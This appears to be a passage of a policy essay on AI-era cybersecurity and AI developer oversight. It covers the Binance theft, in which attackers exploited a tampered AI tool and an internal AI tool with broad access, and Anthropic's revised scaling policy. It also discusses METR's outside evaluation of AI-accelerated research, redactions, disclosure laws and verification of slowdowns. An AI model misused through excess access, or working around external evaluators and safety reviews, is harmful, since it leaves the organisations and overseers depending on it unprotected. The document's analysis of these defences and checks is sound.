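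A staged release gives defenders a new model before the general public gets it, as Anthropic did when it gave approved public-sector teams access to a model that finds software vulnerabilities. The benefit depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the firm Immunefi, said that AI has "made finding weaknesses cheap, while fixing them still runs at human speed", according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in an organisation's software on the first day, hackers who get a similar model when the head start ends could find any that are still unrepaired.

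| Head start | Flaws left if staff fix 20 a week | Flaws left if staff fix 40 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (13 weeks) | 740 | 480 |
| 6 months (26 weeks) | 480 | none |
| 12 months (52 weeks) | none | none |

Doubling the speed of repair helps as much as doubling the head start, and an organisation can do it without anyone else's cooperation. Small organisations may get neither a head start nor faster repairs, because they are less likely to be approved users and have fewer staff to make repairs.

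### How much AI mattered in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, Magalhaes and another specialist told The National that there was no sign the thieves had used AI. Binance's first findings, published on 3 November, mentioned AI in an unexpected context.

According to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an employee downloaded an AI tool that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after interviews with a fake company. On 20 October,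 nine days before the theft, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element in the hack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. The fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permissions did not require a language model. This is compatible with what Magalhaes said, since he was discussing the attackers' AI and Segal the victim's. If an ordinary program with the same access would have served the thieves just as well, Binance's mistake was to give one tool too much access, and it mattered little that the tool used AI. But companies give AI tools wide access because the tools can do many kinds of work, so this mistake may become more common.

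No AI provider could have prevented the theft by banning the thieves from its service. Binance could have limited what its internal tool could access, which is also the most dependable protection against an agent's own mistakes. After the June break-in, it secured only the affected employee, much as the Australian welfare department cancelled individual debts but left the scheme running.

Criminal law was also of limited use. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation, and American police cannot arrest people there. Tracing the money worked better, and about $3 billion of the assets were frozen by the next day. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

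### Stronger defences

Unlike bans, licences and chip controls, precautions by possible victims work whatever model the attacker uses. Segal recommends that people who must run a stranger's code do so on a separate, temporary machine. He also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report a mistake, because someone who was job-hunting on a work computer has good reason to keep quiet.

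Similar precautions help against propaganda. Bolivia's government answered the fake recording with a denial, and fact-checkers investigated other false claims. In at least one case, an editor could have checked a social network's location information and seen that the accounts of an invented American or Western journalist were in Iran. KJZZ reports that Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that published at least 21 articles by four of these invented journalists, is now reviewing how it accepts submissions.

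These precautions burden people who have done nothing wrong, and small publications are the least able to manage them. The precautions also have to keep up with the attackers. An editor might reasonably insist on a video call with every new contributor, but the Binance engineer had a video call with the supposed head of the fake company.

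## Safety promises that AI companies make and judge themselves

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how fast AI companies build stronger models and how carefully they release them. The main limits on both are the companies' own safety policies, in which a developer states which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The developer also judges whether a model has them. Its managers can see far more than a loan officer or a radiologist can, and can stop a model before anyone outside has used it. But they also profit from releasing it, and hardly anybody can make them keep a promise. Anthropic's policy is the most useful one to examine, because it was the first and an outside group has checked parts of it.

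### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Like the rules for laboratories that handle germs, it required stricter precautions for greater dangers. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a threshold (the dangerous abilities that would put a model there) and a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original policy put this less bluntly, stating that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer.

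The first serious test came in May 2025, when evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with the stronger ASL-3 protections, as the policy required. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give early warning, and it had not published those tests. Anthropic had removed this promise in an October 2024 revision, before it had to be kept. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" because the revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current version did include thresholds for ASL-4.

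### What replaced the pause

On 24 February 2026, two days before it publicly refused to drop its limits on military use, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy without the promise to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Time magazine reported that the new policy contains a narrower promise, to delay development if Anthropic's leaders themselves judge both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

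Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. It adds a published list of safety goals, against which the company grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months. The company will "work towards" outside review of those reports, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first, but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed mistakes in them that it could have kept quiet.

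Critics say Anthropic broke its promise to pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observes that investors valued the company at around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but doesn't claim a causal link. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has responded to such critics by listing decisions that cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model and very strict filtering of biology requests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* accepts that the costs were substantial. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself, but outsiders cannot predict when it will do so again, and the rule was meant to make that predictable.

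### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

One of the policy's thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI development. If progress speeds up, dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has safeguards for them. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because its models scored so high on some tests that the tests no longer registered improvement.

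METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. In May, it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case in the previous report, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions (METR, 2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers carried out a much deeper assessment. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

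On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees had said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR also reviewed the August risk report and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

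It is less clear than the doubling suggests whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made research 1.8 times as fast, just under the threshold. Applying the same share to METR's range for the overall speed-up gives 1.24 to 2.6 times. But researchers were already using some AI during METR's baseline period, so a comparison with research before AI would give a higher figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

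Five days after METR's report, Anthropic partly agreed, stating in an amended filing for its public share sale that it had met the threshold, which covers expected as well as observed speed-ups. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Misleading investors in such a filing is illegal, so outsiders have some reason to trust the statement. Under the 2023 policy, the next step would have been to check whether the safeguards were ready and to pause if they were not. The revised policy leaves much more to the company's judgment.

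### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

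This is a good reason not to publish the details, but not to keep them from a regulator who could read them in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Until someone in authority reads it, the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal. By contrast, METR reviewed four companies in a pilot earlier in the year and stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

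METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It still depends on them, because a company that dislikes a review can decline to invite METR back. Australia's Ombudsman was deceived about Robodebt, but could at least press a department for a document it had withheld.

### The trust and the founders

Anthropic also has an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and remove a majority of the board. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a single share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders. Investors who bought shares in November therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

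The trust could, in principle, appoint directors who would block the release of a dangerous model or replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees own shares too, and may lose money if the company slows down. The arrangement does protect the founders from shareholders who want less spending on safety, which is useful as long as the founders want that spending. If fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears and the trust would matter much more. The trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so by August, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

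### Why one company will not stop alone

A small table can illustrate Anthropic's argument about competitors. Two developers each choose between caution and racing, and the invented numbers show how good each outcome is for them.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B is cautious, company A does best by being cautious too (a payoff of 4 against 3). If B races, A does better by racing (2 against 0). Both would prefer that everyone be cautious, but neither wants to be the only cautious one. Let p be the chance that B is cautious. Caution gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so caution is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. Caution is harder to justify with more rivals. Suppose A has four rivals, each 90% likely to be cautious,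 and a single racing rival affects A as much as B's racing did. The chance that all four are cautious is 0.9^4, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds A needs.

The outcome depends heavily on the payoff of 3 for racing alone. If that payoff were 5, each developer would race whatever the other did, and trust between them would not help. Only a penalty of more than 1 for racing would change the choice. The payoff for racing alone may be as high as 5, since Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI.

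The table also leaves out everybody except the developers. A race that ends in a disaster harms billions of people who had no say in it, so the result could be terrible for the world even if each company gets a payoff of 2. The table treats caution as all or nothing, but a company can delay one release by a month. It also treats A and B as equally safe, while Anthropic believes it helps to have a careful company among the leaders. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, argued the opposite in a debate described in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), saying that a company that worries about the danger and builds the technology anyway "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

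### Disclosure laws

A law can bind every developer at once. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* describes the reasoning of the experts who advised the state. They noted that tobacco and energy companies knew more about their products' risks than the public did, and thought outside assessment could have led to better policy.

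The law's weakness is that companies write the framework they must follow. They can also legally remove a promise from it, provided they publish the new version and their reasons. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. METR found that those models were speeding up Anthropic's research.

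The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. There has been little visible enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI denied it, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, which has fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and takes effect in January 2027.

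Some opponents of these laws say they help large companies by burdening small ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". That criticism doesn't fit the California law well, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A better objection is that companies may have to follow different rules in each of the 50 states. Congress could replace the state laws with one federal law, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would override much of what they require. Calvin fears the draft would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous release.

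### The European code and international talks

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to assess severe risks from their most capable models and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, while xAI signed only that chapter. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, a much larger potential penalty than California's, but its slow work on X shows how long such a case could take.

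International talks have so far produced promises with no penalties for breaking them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general declaration.

Amodei made the latest attempt on 12 September 2026, when he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR was studying Anthropic's doubled pace at the time. Amodei may still have been sincere, since a developer in the table can want everyone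 to slow down and still refuse to go first. But a voluntary agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese ones and would depend on each company believing the others.

### A legal ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Its great advantage is that it would remove the reward for racing within the United States, so no company would lose by being careful. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone see no sense in waiting for evidence of harm.

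Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI, and defining what to ban is difficult. That month, Casar made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI his priority for the next Congress. But METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them. Lawmakers would have to decide how much assistance to allow at companies where AI already writes most of the code.

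The other common fear is that a pause favours whoever ignores it. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept their present speed, a year's pause in the United States alone would put them six months ahead. But they might slow down, since they learn from American models, and the American lead is longer than it looks because the companies have unreleased models. These points weaken the objection to a short pause much more than the objection to one with no end date, which is why supporters of a long pause usually want a treaty.

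### How anyone could check a slowdown

A treaty would need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors can find large data centres from their size and power use, and governments already track advanced chips. But Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so inspectors who only counted chips would have missed the change.

Outside evaluators would need to see inside the companies. Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, as part of Amodei's proposal. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published its record of how well its models predict unseen text and suggested that rivals do the same, so that everyone could track the pace of progress. Publishing these figures takes little effort and reveals few secrets, but a company could leave out its best model, and the figures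 don't measure improvements made in later stages of training. Evaluators with access to internal records could detect an omitted model and probably the later improvements too, but only if companies could not choose which records they see. Governments would also have to agree on evaluators whom both Washington and Beijing trusted.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Employees can put pressure on a company without waiting for a law. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. Their work strengthens those companies, and their presence makes the companies look more responsible than they may be. A developer that lost many of its best researchers at once would also slow down, even if its policy did not require it to.

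One argument for staying at an AI company rather than resigning is that insiders can do more. Someone has to design the safeguards, and less cautious people might replace those who leave. METR's assessment also depended on insiders, since two Anthropic researchers met its team frequently and spent a great deal of time collecting data for it. A single resignation probably changes little unless the person also reveals something new to the public, while a safety researcher who stays may improve a model that millions of people use.

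That argument assumes that managers listen. Employees could test this by telling their managers in advance what would make them leave, such as a release against the advice of the company's own safety team. The threat would be stronger if many employees agreed on the same condition.
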